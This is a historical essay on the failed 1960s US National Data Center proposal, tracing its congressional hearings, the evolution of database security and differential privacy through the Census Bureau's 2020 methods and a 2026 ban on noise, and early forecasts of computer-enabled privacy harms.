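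Long's subcommittee returned to the subject on March 14 and 15, 1967, this time with the computer as its main topic. Long said he wanted to strike a balance between privacy and "computerized efficiency". Kaysen went through his report. Speakers from a St. Louis development corporation described a proposed regional economic data bank, a sign that the idea had spread beyond Washington. Asked whether he favored a national center, Census Bureau director Ross Eckler said he should not have an opinion on the matter. He saw long-run benefits, and hoped the center's safeguards would be at least as strict as his bureau's. Long warned that if planners ignored private interests, "we might be creating a form of Frankenstein monster".

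The center got a friendlier hearing from the Joint Economic Committee, whose members cared about the quality of the statistics. Its Subcommittee on Economic Statistics held hearings on four days in May and June 1967. Dunn, Ruggles and Bowman testified again, and the chairman, Senator Herman Talmadge, opened with the country's growing need for data. In August the committee reported that existing information was "totally inadequate to meet the changing policy needs of our times" and recommended integrating the statistical programs and establishing a national statistical center. Holt describes the hearings of 1966 and 1967 as dominated by concern for privacy and civil liberties, but these were mainly about making federal statistics more useful.

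Experts had reservations about the center. Ewan Clague, a former commissioner of labor statistics, supported it on condition that it kept data confidential, but said that outsiders could not make good use of raw data without help from people who knew it. Frederick Stephan, a statistician at Princeton, thought that a center would be unwise if it took over work that agencies could do themselves. He said that nobody had studied exactly what it would hold and that it might cost more than Congress would pay. He wanted experiments and a cost-benefit analysis first.

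Kraus calls this committee the center's only support in Congress. In its *Interim Report*, the Senate Select Committee on Small Business agreed with Kaysen that federal statistics needed a new organization, but pointed out that agencies had automated only a quarter of their reports and records, and that putting the rest on computers would cost an enormous amount. This objection would not have affected the plan of Ruggles's original committee, which covered only data already in machine-readable form. It was more of a problem for Kaysen's plan to bring in all large-scale bodies of data.

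Representative Jackson Betts of Ohio answered the Joint Economic Committee within weeks. He told the House that no legal safeguard would stop "an overzealous bureaucrat or autocratic government" from using the center against its critics. Betts was also trying to make all but seven census questions voluntary. Gallagher opposed this because he thought voluntary answers would make the census no more reliable than a poll. Gallagher did not object to the government asking questions and cared more about what happened to the answers.

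Long's subcommittee met once more on computer privacy, on February 6, 1968. By then its interests extended well beyond the center. Paul Armer of RAND, for instance, testified about electronic payments, and RAND published his testimony that April as *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society* (Armer, 1968).

### The Budget Bureau's retreat

In February 1967 Schultze met Gallagher and agreed that the center, if Congress approved it, would hold only statistical summaries and samples. A month later Gallagher announced that the bureau would do nothing further until the consequences had been fully studied. Bowman repeated the promise in his testimony to the Joint Economic Committee's subcommittee, saying the center would hold "no universe data", meaning no file that covered every person or business in the country. He now wanted to put the center inside an existing agency, and he expected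 Congress to give it legal protection like the Census Bureau's. Zwick described much the same plan in a speech to the American Bar Association that August and ruled out investigative files.

Work on the data center continued in the meantime. In July 1967 the bureau set up a group, mostly government statisticians, to pick the hundred most important federal statistical series. In August Schultze told Zwick to draw up a detailed technical plan. Joseph Califano, the President's special assistant, had asked for a study of merging the Census Bureau with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Schultze wrote that this would be "a good means of killing the data center", which suggests that he had not yet given up the plan.

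Late in 1967, two and a half years after the Ruggles report, Bowman began drafting a bill, the Federal Statistical Service Center Act. It would have placed the center in the Commerce Department, kept most of the functions that the three reports had proposed, and barred the center from giving outside researchers identifiable information. Bowman wanted privacy safeguards in both the bill and the computer system but admitted that he was unsure how to build them. The draft was still circulating inside the bureau in May 1968, and nobody introduced it in Congress.

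Zwick had succeeded Schultze as director in January 1968. That spring he told Gallagher that the bureau would prepare a "specific, concrete plan" and consult widely on it before bringing a proposal to Congress. He doubted that this would happen soon, given the bureau's other priorities. Gallagher considered the delay a victory and said he was "frankly delighted". That May, the N.Z. Press Association's wire story *Americans on File* reported that the idea had faltered despite five favorable government reports in two years, and that Gallagher was the biggest reason.

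In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until the technical requirements for protecting privacy had been fully explored, much as Horton's exchange with Baran had suggested. It also recommended that any center the government built keep its data in aggregate form and belong to an independent commission rather than an existing agency. The subcommittee's position on independence was closer to that of Kaysen's academics than to the Budget Bureau's, though for different reasons. Bowman retired in 1969. By 1970, when the Budget Bureau became the Office of Management and Budget, its staff had stopped working on the center.

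### Why the center failed

Yorsz holds that the proposal had failed by the autumn of 1966, and that Schultze had by then dismissed it as politically impossible. Kraus, working from the Budget Bureau's papers, shows that officials were still planning a center more than a year later. Yorsz relied heavily on interviews from the mid-1970s, when the participants already knew the outcome, so the bureau's papers are better evidence on dates. But he is right that the large center Ruggles and Kaysen wanted had no chance after the hearings. The bureau was planning a smaller one in 1967 and 1968.

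The public outcry helped end the proposal, as the concessions that followed show. Schultze gave up complete files after talking to Gallagher, and Zwick promised him further consultation. But Congress never voted on the center, because the Budget Bureau never sent it a bill. Officials could have defended the smaller version, with the Joint Economic Committee behind them, but hardly any wanted the center badly enough to do so. Schultze was sympathetic but busy with other matters, and Bowman had little enthusiasm for the idea and did not want to fight for it. In November 1966 an interagency group that the President had asked for could not agree on where to put a center. Two months later the Census Bureau told an advisory committee of economists that most government records could not be matched, and that matching the rest would be very expensive.

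Statisticians were also divided. The American Statistical Association supported the idea in principle in 1967 but told the Budget Bureau that Kaysen's recommendations went "too far, too fast". A. C. Rosander, a former government statistician, criticized the task force for neglecting the details of confidentiality and for claiming savings it had not shown. Theodore Woolsey, director of the National Center for Health Statistics, thought that enthusiasts for data banks were "wildly optimistic about what is really available". Some researchers blamed the press or the public's fear of computers, but the profession that stood to gain most from the center never united behind it. The outcry made the center hard to defend, and its few supporters in government were unwilling to do so.

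The Vietnam War probably mattered less. Yorsz argues that the worsening war in late 1967 demoralized the federal bureaucracy and left the Budget Bureau with little energy for answering Congress. The timing fits, since work slowed between summer 1967 and spring 1968, and Zwick mentioned other priorities. He did not say the war was one of them, though, and the bureau had already made its main concessions by then.

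Zwick put off the plan in the spring of 1968, months before Nixon was elected. Yorsz writes that the new administration's dislike of centralized government shelved the center for good, but that dislike can at most explain why nobody took the plan up again. In August 1970 Nixon appointed a commission on federal statistics and asked it to look at the underlying problem of storage and access, but its members did not propose a reorganization.

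Yorsz thinks that with another year to prepare, the proponents could have settled their differences and worked out how to present the center, but he doubts that any version would have got past Gallagher's subcommittee. The conduct of Kaysen's task force supports his doubt. Although its members had seen the whole summer's criticism, in October they asked for the largest version of the center and gave privacy a two-page annex. Dunn later said he had felt as though he "were playing the lead in a Chaplinesque movie", an innocent professor who bumbled from one incident to the next.

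The subcommittee's terms would have ended the project in any case. The economists wanted the center mainly to link records, which would have been impossible if it kept its data only in aggregate form.

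## Whether safeguards could have protected a statistical center

Edgar Dunn had distinguished statistical systems from intelligence systems by what they release. Since the center would have had to keep identifiers on its records, his distinction could hold only if unauthorized people could not get at the records and readers could not work back from the published figures to the people behind them. Engineers were beginning to study the first problem in 1966. Few people outside the census offices thought about the second before 1970, and computer scientists did not find a widely accepted way to measure how well a system solved it until 2006.

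### Security for shared computers

By the mid-1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from terminals connected by telephone line, so one user's program ran next to other users' data. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* reproduces the list of safeguards that Paul Baran of RAND gave the subcommittee with such systems in mind. He wanted light encryption on communication lines and in storage, "not super-duper unbreakable cryptography", to make eavesdropping a waste of time. Outside auditors would inspect operating programs at random, in case a programmer had left a "secret door". The system would record the source of every request and alert a human operator when one source made an unusual number of requests across different files.

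Baran said the same year that hardly anyone had studied the subject. Hoffman's 1969 survey, *Computers and Privacy*, mostly credits Congress with changing this. The Spring Joint Computer Conference of April 1967, where Gallagher listed his five threats, devoted a session to privacy. There Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, described weak points in a shared computer's staff, hardware, software and especially communications. The military called this the security problem, while civilians called it the privacy problem. Ware thought the civilian version was less clearly defined, both legally and practically.

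Harold Petersen and Rein Turn, also of RAND, matched threats with countermeasures at the same session. An intruder might tap a line, sign on with someone else's password, or slip in requests while a legitimate user's terminal was connected but idle. An authorized user might browse other people's files, and an operator might steal a tape. A password does not stop a wiretapper, who can record it. Encryption helps against wiretaps and stolen tapes, but it does not stop an operator who has the key. Petersen and Turn therefore recommended several layers of protection, including access controls, encryption, monitoring of requests, and checks on the staff and the equipment.

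Very little of this was in use. In nearly all the systems that Hoffman surveyed, one password opened a user's directory and every file in it. A snooper could get the password from a wiretap or the ribbon of the terminal's typewriter, and on some systems could get it by repeated guessing. Protection applied only to whole files. If a file held both addresses and diagnoses, anyone who could read the addresses could read the diagnoses. A user of Multics, an advanced time-sharing system, who wanted to combine sensitive data with a colleague's ordinary data had to make a second, merged file and then correct every mistake in both. A center that existed to merge files would have had this problem constantly.

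Finer control was possible but expensive. Hoffman knew of one working system that controlled access record by record, from a recent thesis by David Hsiao. For each user, it kept a list of the protected fields in other people's files. Suppose 200 users each own ten files with three private fields, and each may read the files of 50 others. By Hoffman's formula, the system must maintain 200 × 50 × 10 × 3 = 300,000 entries. Baran (1968), in *On the Engineer's Responsibility in Protecting Privacy*, explained that such protection was rare because safeguards cost money and engineers had learned to do a job as cheaply as they could.

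Hoffman's survey also bears on Ruggles's argument that centralizing files could protect privacy better. An intruder who breaks into a central system generally gets more information for the same effort. The center would therefore have needed stronger protection than the separate agencies to be equally safe.

However, the center could have avoided many of these problems by not having terminals. Ruggles and Dunn described a service in which staff ran the job and gave the researcher a table. A locked building and a guarded tape library could have supported this service. Turn and Ware (1976), in *Privacy and Security Issues in Information Systems*, wrote that solutions to physical security were well in hand by then, while totally secure software was "still unattainable".

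Locks and encryption would still have left a statistical center's records exposed to its staff and to officials with a legal right to see them. Turn and Ware pointed out that most personal information had no protection from a subpoena, so a researcher who had promised confidentiality could be forced to choose between surrendering the records and accepting the penalties for contempt.

### Questions that single out one person

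In his 1966 testimony, Dunn proposed that, as a safeguard, a data bank release only statistical summaries. Lance Hoffman and William Miller of Stanford responded in 1970 by showing that someone could still have used the center to compile a dossier, even if it had kept every intruder out and released only totals. Statisticians call this statistical disclosure, which means learning a fact about an identifiable person from data released only as statistics.

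They imagined a data bank that reports how many people fit a description. The snooper already knows some harmless facts about Richard Roe. He is a 39-year-old lawyer in New York City with four children, has married twice, and earned degrees from Harvard and MIT in particular years. If the data bank reports that one person fits all of this, the snooper adds "has been convicted of a felony" and asks again. An answer of 1 means that Roe has a conviction, and 0 means that he doesn't. The snooper can repeat this for every item in the file. Removing names doesn't help, because the known facts are enough to identify Roe. The method can also work when more than one person fits the description. If 57 people fit what the snooper knows about John Doe, and 57 people fit that description and earn more than $50,000, then Doe earns more than $50,000.

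Census offices already had a partial defense, which was to avoid publishing small counts. A constructed example shows how to get around it. The system refuses to report any count under 10. The snooper knows that a certain physician is 52, lives in district 7 and is in the file, and asks four questions:

| Question | Everyone in the group | Treated for mental illness |
|---|---|---|
| Male physicians | 214 | 31 |
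| Male physicians, except those aged 52 in district 7 | 213 | 30 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The first column shows that he is the only male physician of his age in his district. The second shows that the one man who drops out of the count has received treatment for mental illness. All four answers are well above 10, so the system releases them.

A human reviewer could easily miss this too. The center's staff would have checked each table for very small groups, and each of these tables would pass. To catch it, they would have had to compare every new table with all the old ones. With 1,000 tables there are 499,500 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more. Two snoopers could also split the questions between them. Hoffman and Miller recommended programs that watch for long runs of similar questions, but conceded that a snooper who hid his questions among ordinary ones would be hard to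 catch.

### How much error a safe answer needs

The pair of questions in the example is a simple form of what later researchers called a tracker. Jan Schlörer described the method in 1975, and in 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that a single tracker was often enough to obtain confidential information from anywhere in a data bank.

Suppose a file covers 5,000 people, 2,600 men and 2,400 women, and the system refuses to give counts under 10 or over 4,990. The snooper wants to know how many people are male physicians aged 52 in district 7 who have had treatment, a question the system will refuse. He instead asks how many people are men *or* fit that description, and gets 2,600. Then he asks how many are women *or* fit that description, and gets 2,401. Together the two answers count everybody once and anyone who fits the description a second time. They add up to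 5,001, so one person fits. The same method works for any other description, so the refusal rule protects nobody.

If exact answers reveal information about individuals, a system can give slightly wrong ones. Rounding to the nearest 5 would hide the physician, since 31 and 30 both become 30. But 33 becomes 35 and 32 becomes 30, so a snooper who can vary the group will eventually find one where adding or removing one person changes the rounded count.

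In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that the problem is general. Suppose n people each have a yes-or-no secret, and a system reports roughly how many people in any chosen group would answer yes. If its errors are always much smaller than the square root of n, someone who asks enough random questions can recover almost everyone's secret with a practical amount of computing. This is true whether the errors come from rounding or are random. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so errors of a few people either way would not protect them from someone who asks many thousands of questions.

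Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published a way of measuring protection in 2006, and Dwork named it differential privacy in her own paper that year. A method of answering questions from a data bank is differentially private if changing any one person's record makes no answer more than e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) means better protection. For a count, a system can meet the standard by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε.

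In the physician example, a snooper who already knows that 30 of the other 213 men have had treatment would put the chance for this man at 14%. If he then asks for the count of all male physicians who have had treatment, an answer with ε = 1 is off by 1 on average and can't raise his estimate above 31%. With ε = 0.1, the answer can't raise it above about 15%, but the average error is 10. An error that size would badly distort a count of 31 but make no real difference to a count of 10,000.

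Each further answer weakens the protection. If the snooper could ask the same question 100 times with fresh noise at ε = 1, he could average the answers, and most of the noise would cancel out. The system must therefore set a limit on the total ε for all its answers, usually called a privacy budget, and stop answering when it reaches that limit.

### The Census Bureau's attack on its own tables

The 2010 census tables relied mainly on an older method called swapping, in which the bureau exchanged some households' records between places before it made the tables. The bureau later tested whether outsiders could rebuild the individual records from the published figures. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a block has four residents, and three tables describe them:

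- By sex and age, there is a man and a woman in their early thirties, a man over 65, and a girl under 10.
- By race and age, one of the people in their thirties is Black and the other is white, and the man over 65 and the girl are white.
- By race and sex, one man is Black and one is white, and both female residents are white.

No table combines age, sex and race. But the older man is white, so the Black man must be the one in his thirties, and the woman in her thirties must be white. This recovers all four records. Anyone with a commercial list of names, addresses, ages and sexes can then attach names to them.

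The bureau did this for the whole country. John Abowd, its chief scientist, reported the results when Alabama sued over the 2020 census. The rebuilt records matched the confidential ones exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for 46% of the population, and for 71% if age could be a year off. Matching the rebuilt records with commercial lists correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. With better lists of names and addresses, the figure rose to 179 million.

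Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota raised the strong objection that the bureau had no control group for its headline figures. (Ruggles is a demographer, not the economist of the same surname who chaired the 1965 committee.) In their simulation, someone who guessed would have made most of the same matches by chance. In a block where nearly everyone is white, for example, guessing that a resident is white will usually be correct.

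In 2023 the bureau's researchers tested the attack on people whose race or ethnicity was uncommon in their block, where guessing fails. An outsider could tell from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect for 70% of blocks, which held 97 million people. For the 3.4 million people in those blocks whose race or ethnicity was uncommon there, the attack inferred both correctly 95% of the time. I think this settles whether reconstruction works, but not how much harm it would do, since neighbors usually know one another's age, sex and race. The center's matched files, by contrast, would have contained incomes and work histories.

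For the 2020 census the bureau used differential privacy. It published exact state populations and added noise to the counts of people in smaller places. Many users complained that the noise made figures for small places unreliable. The formal guarantee was also weak. The bureau set ε at 17.14 for the redistricting tables on people, which in principle allows one answer to be about 28 million times as likely with one version of the data as with the other. That total covers all the tables and levels of geography, so no single figure had that little protection, but it is far larger than the values in the physician example.

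### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned the method. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes accurate and objective information a primary goal and forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to use noise in any statistical product. The agencies should instead make figures coarser, by rounding them or combining groups, and withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping, so the bureau can no longer use either that method, which it used in 2010, or the one it used in 2020.

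The department's stated reason was public confidence. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a spokesperson said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined trust in its statistics, but did not respond to a request for examples. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters consider the older methods more transparent and easier to understand. They have a point, since anyone who sees a count rounded to the nearest ten knows it is off by at most five.

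But coarser figures aren't always more accurate. Rounding to the nearest ten produces an average error of 2.5, against 1 for noise at ε = 1 on a single count. The law still requires confidentiality, so the bureau must now protect people mainly by publishing less. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data or both, and notes that even critics of the 2020 method are worried. The association thinks some county data may be hard to publish, and Kansas has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say the order moves the bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the bureau's own simulated attacks showed to be insufficient. Abowd, who has left the bureau, told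 NPR that the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign and that most mapmakers would probably find heavily coarsened data unusable.

Accounts differ on how much data the bureau will stop publishing. Its leaders answered questions at a statisticians' conference in Boston on August 2. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, which relied on notes from audience members, reported that the leaders confirmed the bureau would stop publishing entire data sets. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reported from the same session that the bureau was not discontinuing any data products. The bureau may keep every product but remove much of the detail, which would explain part of the disagreement.

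The order has already caused delays. Two days after the Boston session, the Census Bureau (2026) said it had no release date for the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. In September more than 100 organizations asked the Commerce Secretary to postpone the order, according to The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026).

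For the 2030 census, the bureau plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027 and decide on its methods after public comment. A new administration could also revoke the order before the count. Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that the White House budget office has been reviewing a proposal to add a citizenship question, with comments due by October 13. Citizenship would be more sensitive than anything the bureau rebuilt from the 2010 tables.

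### Which technical claims held up

Baran and Dunn were both right in 1966 that good design could make a break-in expensive but not impossible. Dunn, however, wrongly thought that a system was statistical if it released only statistics. Hoffman and Miller showed four years later that such a system can answer questions about one person. Differential privacy largely vindicated the National Bureau of Standards specialists, who had expected mathematics to solve the disclosure problem, but it came 40 years later. It also requires the system to give slightly wrong answers and stop after a limited number of them, which none of the proposals had mentioned.

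Baran came closest to foreseeing this. When Representative Horton asked whether a system could be designed to give out only statistical information, Baran replied that perhaps it could, if its users already knew every question they would want to ask. An agency that knows its questions in advance can publish a fixed set of tables and divide its privacy budget among them. But the center appealed mainly because researchers could bring it new questions.

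The Budget Bureau's 1967 promise to hold only samples was probably the best technical safeguard offered. A snooper who doesn't know whether a person is in the sample learns much less from a count. But sampling would have made the center less useful. If two agencies had each drawn a separate 1-in-1,000 sample of the country's 194 million people, only about 194 people would have been in both. To avoid this, the agencies would have had to choose the same people, for instance by the last three digits of their Social Security numbers. Even then, a city of 50,000 would have had about 50 people in the file, too few for the neighborhood studies the planners of the social programs wanted.

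The critics were therefore right that the center could not have kept its proponents' promises, though often for the wrong reasons. Many feared the computer itself, but the center could have kept out most intruders with 1960s methods if it had no remote terminals. Its own managers, and any agency with a legal right to the tapes, could have looked up a person's record directly. Differential privacy would not have prevented this, because it only limits what outsiders can learn from published figures.

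## Predictions of computer-enabled harm, 1964 to 1973

Most writers on the dangers of computerized records in these years were lawyers and social scientists. They worried more about organizations that held files legally and shared them than about intruders, and much of their evidence came from paper files. Some of their forecasts were specific enough to check. In 1972 Alan Westin, who had made one of the more pessimistic forecasts, published the first study of what computers had changed in record-keeping.

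### The trade in files

Vance Packard published *The Naked Society* in 1964, before anyone had proposed the National Data Center. He criticized the center in his 1966 testimony, though some accounts wrongly place that criticism in the book. The book described an existing market in confidential information. *The Files*, Karst's 1966 article on the law of personal records, repeated some of Packard's prices. An arrest record cost $10, and a credit report cost $5 or $10 for a buyer who did not subscribe to the credit bureau. Packard valued privacy partly because it let people "make a fresh start", which is hard for someone whose old arrest record is for sale.

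Karst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked how computers would change the trade in personal information among investigators. He counted at least a dozen files on an ordinary young adult who had finished school and military service, including one in the FBI's fingerprint collection for people with no criminal record. People had supplied nearly all the information themselves, to get a job, a loan or an insurance policy. They may not have understood that investigators traded it with one another, "from the Diners Club to the rogues' gallery".

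Karst argued that computers would substantially cut the time and marginal cost of investigating any one person. If an investigation used a dozen files at $10 each, checking 1,000 applicants for ordinary jobs would cost $120,000, and few employers would bother. If a computer cut the price to $1 a file, the same check would cost $12,000. The harm is that investigations become cheap enough to run on people whom nobody would have investigated before, which can happen without bad motives or a central data bank.

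He distinguished two kinds of harm. The wrong person might get the information, or the right person might get information that was false, incomplete or misleading. The courts offered little help with either. The subject of a file could win damages for the disclosure of true information only if it reached a large number of people, and investigators normally told only their clients. If the information was false, defamation law usually excused anyone who had given it in good faith to a prospective lender, employer or insurer.

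Karst also doubted that consent meant much, since a person who needs work will answer an employer's questions and a tenant in a housing shortage will answer a landlord's. He thought this pressure was a reason to strictly limit passing the answers on to others.

Even the law that protected census answers turned out to have a gap. It barred the Commerce Department from using companies' census reports for anything but statistics, but it did not cover the copies that companies kept. In 1961 the Supreme Court made the St. Regis Paper Company give its copies to the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business. Congress protected such copies in 1962. The Census Bureau had disclosed nothing, so its good record survived, but the gap had come to light only because another agency wanted the data.

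### Privacy as control over information

Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) gave the debate its best-known definition of privacy. He described it as a claim that people and organizations have to decide what others may learn about them, at what time and by what means. Karst had written in similar terms of an interest in "selective disclosure". In this sense, a patient who tells a doctor about an old illness loses no privacy, but does lose some if the doctor's file reaches an insurer and then an employer, even if the file is accurate and neither acts on it.

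Carl Kaysen and Edgar Dunn had defended the center by arguing that misuse of its records was unlikely. Under Westin's definition, taxpayers would have lost some privacy as soon as the IRS copied its tapes for the center, because nobody would have asked them. Since almost any transfer without consent counts as a loss, the definition makes a forecast of lost privacy easy to confirm, but it doesn't measure how much a particular transfer matters. Westin did not treat the claim to privacy as absolute. Armer told Senator Long's subcommittee that Westin often pointed to a conflict between the individual's right to privacy and society's right to know.

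Westin made his most concrete forecast in "The Snooping Machine", a 1968 *Playboy* article quoted by Gizmodo. It follows an imaginary man named Roger through 1975. In the story, everyone in the country has four master files, covering education, employment, finances and citizenship. The citizenship file is a single federal, state and local dossier of everything in Roger's life that the government considers relevant. His spending and travel leave a permanent record.

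Westin also wrote that a new laser memory system could store about 20 double-spaced pages of information about every American on one 4,800-foot reel of tape. At 1,500 characters a page and 200 million people, that is 6 trillion characters, about 24 times the most that the Ruggles committee's whole inventory could have held. It would have filled some 750,000 ordinary reels. If the claim was right, the sheer volume of records would soon no longer protect anyone. But collecting the 20 pages and matching them to the right people would still have been the harder job.

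### Arthur Miller and the dossier society

Arthur R. Miller, a law professor at the University of Michigan, attacked the center more directly. He testified before Long's subcommittee on March 14, 1967. *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* quotes a passage in which he imagined a "transparent world" where a casual observer could see anyone's finances, associations and health. He thought real power would then lie with "a few overzealous members of a bureaucratic elite" rather than with politicians or generals.

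That November, Miller (1967) made the argument to readers of *The Atlantic* in *The National Data Center and Personal Privacy*. He also listed benefits, such as computers that might give early warning of a heart attack and data banks from which a distant doctor could get the antidote to a poison. He warned that a central computer "might become the heart of a government surveillance system". Boing Boing's *Dangers of a giant national database* (2008) called the article "eerily prescient", but Miller wrote about what might happen, and such a forecast is hard to prove wrong.

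Miller expanded his case in an article for the *Michigan Law Review* in 1969 and in his book *The Assault on Privacy* in 1971. By then the Budget Bureau had given up on the center, and he was writing about many connected data banks instead of one central computer. Holt quotes his forecast that terminals in homes, schools and offices, linked to local and international networks, would become "our primary source of knowledge".

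Miller gave a short version of his argument in a March 1971 lecture at the University of Illinois, "The Dossier Society". The text is in the Domestic Council Committee on the Right of Privacy's *Privacy, A Public Concern*, a collection that grew out of a government seminar in December 1974. He gave several reasons to expect harm, some stronger than others.

The first prediction was that organizations would collect more information because they could handle more. He compared this to Parkinson's law, the rule that work expands to fill the time available, and noted that the 1970 income tax form had more questions than the 1960 one. He expected agencies and companies to go on to collect information about people's associations, movements, medical histories and attitudes toward institutions. The tax forms are weak evidence, since Congress also changed the tax law between 1960 and 1970.

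He was more convincing about missing context, which had also come up at Gallagher's hearings. A file might show that a man was arrested in 1942, convicted of a felony and sentenced to three years in Leavenworth, a federal prison. The man may have been a conscientious objector. Another file might show a six-month sentence for criminal trespass but omit that the man had joined a civil rights demonstration and that a higher court later struck down the law he was convicted under. Both files are accurate but incomplete, so checking them for errors would not help either man when he applied for a job.

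Like Charles Reich at those hearings, Miller thought that people would trust a computerized record more and check it less. His best example was a young woman named Melinda, who could not find work for some time after college. Her university file said "Melinda's mother is emotionally unstable". A sixth-grade teacher who had met the mother only casually wrote the comment, and it stayed in Melinda's records for 15 years. The teacher must have written it in the mid-1950s, when schools kept their records on paper, and it was kept only on paper for most of those years, so the case is good evidence that files can hurt people but much weaker evidence about computers.

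He also replied to the argument that computer files were safer because they were harder to get at and to read. Like Hoffman, he pointed out that breaking into a central system offers a greater return. Suppose an investigator has to pay $50 for each of ten paper files about one person, or $300 to get into a central system that holds all ten. The central system is harder to enter, but each file from it costs $30 instead of $50.

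Miller's last mechanism could cause harm even if no one used the files. People who know that someone is recording their political activity may avoid it, in case the record hurts them later. He pointed to the Army's files on lawful protest groups and wrote that "Nineteen eighty-four is a state of mind". This effect is plausible but hard to test, because it concerns activity that did not take place.

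Rather than a ban on data banks, Miller wanted limits on what organizations could record, regular deletion of old data, a right for people to see their own files, and probably an independent agency to supervise these rules. He conceded that he might sound "slightly alarmist" and said he was trying to counteract complacency. Like Westin with his story about Roger, Miller made his forecasts partly to prevent what they described.

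### Payment records

Paul Armer of RAND made the most exact argument of the period, in his testimony of February 1968. He was discussing a future "cashless and checkless society", in which computers would handle most payments, and he named four features of a payment system that determine how much it reveals:

- the share of payments it records;
- the amount of detail about each payment that reaches the computer;
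- how far it centralizes the information;
- how quickly the information gets there.

The systems of 1968 scored low on most of these. A bank's computer could read only the amount of a check and the bank and account numbers. Someone would have had to look at the check to learn the payee's name. A credit card slip usually had more detail about the purchase, but little of that went into a computer either. A universal card that reported each sale immediately would record the buyer, seller, time and amount, and the place would be easy to infer. Speed mattered because information about where someone is loses its value quickly.

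Experts expected such a society to arrive between 1975 and 2000, and Armer declined to be more precise. He thought that people who expected small purchases to stay off the computer were underestimating how fast costs would fall. Computing power was getting ten times cheaper every four years. At that rate, computing that cost 10 cents in 1968 would cost about a fifth of a cent by 1975. Terminals and labor were getting cheaper more slowly, so the cost of a whole transaction would fall less.

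Armer did not expect cash to disappear, but he thought the option of using it would protect nobody. A husband who always pays by card might see his wife's birthday present on sale and buy it with cash. The large cash payment would stand out on the monthly statement, and she would wonder what he was up to. In a system where people seldom use cash, Armer said, any large cash purchase "is automatically suspect".

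He also gave a present-day example. An acquaintance had asked an airline employee about a friend, and the employee, a stranger, typed in the friend's name and handed over his full itinerary. Some airline systems also held hotel bookings and car rentals. When an associate of Armer's asked the Civil Aeronautics Board for its position, the board replied that it had none and left the matter to the airlines.

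Armer also saw that people could be identified from files without names, two years before Lance Hoffman and William Miller published their example of Richard Roe. He had once run a salary survey in which companies sent cards without names through an accounting firm. When he sorted the cards by salary, he could immediately name the person behind each of the top ten. He brought this up because the United Planning Organization, an antipoverty agency in Washington, was offering the absence of names as a safeguard for its data bank.

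He did not expect the market to solve the problem soon, because the people credit bureaus report on are not their customers. Privacy also had no organized constituency beyond a few legislators, some scholars and writers, and the American Civil Liberties Union. He wanted an executive agency to take responsibility for privacy, much as the Defense Department does for defense.

### Which forecasts anyone could check

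Few of these writers gave dates. An exception was Eugene Levin, who wrote in *Astronautics and Aeronautics* in November 1973. The Domestic Council Committee on the Right of Privacy quoted his warning in its reading list. By 1976, he thought, it would be "extremely difficult" to build the necessary controls into financial and government networks, and by 1980 people could "only" expect "to preside over chaos". The main forecasts were:

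| Forecast | Who would do what, and how | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karst, 1966 | Investigators would use computers to compile personal histories quickly and cheaply | Anyone who applies for a job, loan or insurance | No date |
| Miller, 1967 | Government officials would use the center's computer to inspect finances, associations and health | Anyone with records in the center | No date |
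| Westin, 1968 | Governments would merge their records into one citizenship file, alongside three other master files | Everyone in the country | 1975 |
| Armer, 1968 | A payment network would record nearly every purchase, and large cash payments would look suspicious | Everyone who buys things | 1975 to 2000 |
| Miller, 1971 | Agencies and companies would ask more intrusive questions as their computers allowed | Applicants, customers and taxpayers | No date |
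| Miller, 1971 | People would avoid lawful politics because someone might be keeping a file | Protesters and their sympathizers | No date |
| Levin, 1973 | Financial and government networks would outgrow any attempt to control them | Everyone in their files | 1976 to 1980 |

### Westin and Baker's study

The National Academy of Sciences' computer science board sponsored a three-year study of how computers were affecting records about people. The Russell Sage Foundation paid $164,000 for it, and Westin directed it with a staff of seven scholars. He and the sociologist Michael Baker published the results in 1972 as *Databanks in a Free Society*.

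The staff collected documents from more than 500 agencies and companies and received mail survey replies from more than 1,500. They also visited 55 organizations that were among the most advanced users of computers in sensitive fields. The book profiles 14 of these, including the Social Security Administration, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, Bank of America, the Kansas City police and the Mormon church. Choosing advanced users made sense because any effect of computers should have appeared there first.

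According to Westin's summary, which the Domestic Council Committee on the Right of Privacy reprinted, the feared effects had not yet appeared in the overwhelming majority of the 55 organizations. These organizations were not collecting more intrusive information because of computers and had not begun to share confidential data with new recipients. None of the attempts at "total" consolidation that had caused alarm in the 1960s had succeeded. Even the most computerized organizations kept their most sensitive information on paper.

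Organizations had mostly carried their old rules over to the new machines. Their policies on whether people could see and challenge their records stayed the same after they bought computers. Where the staff found impersonal decisions or excessive trust in the file, the organization had already been processing people that way with paper. Melinda's case fits this finding well.

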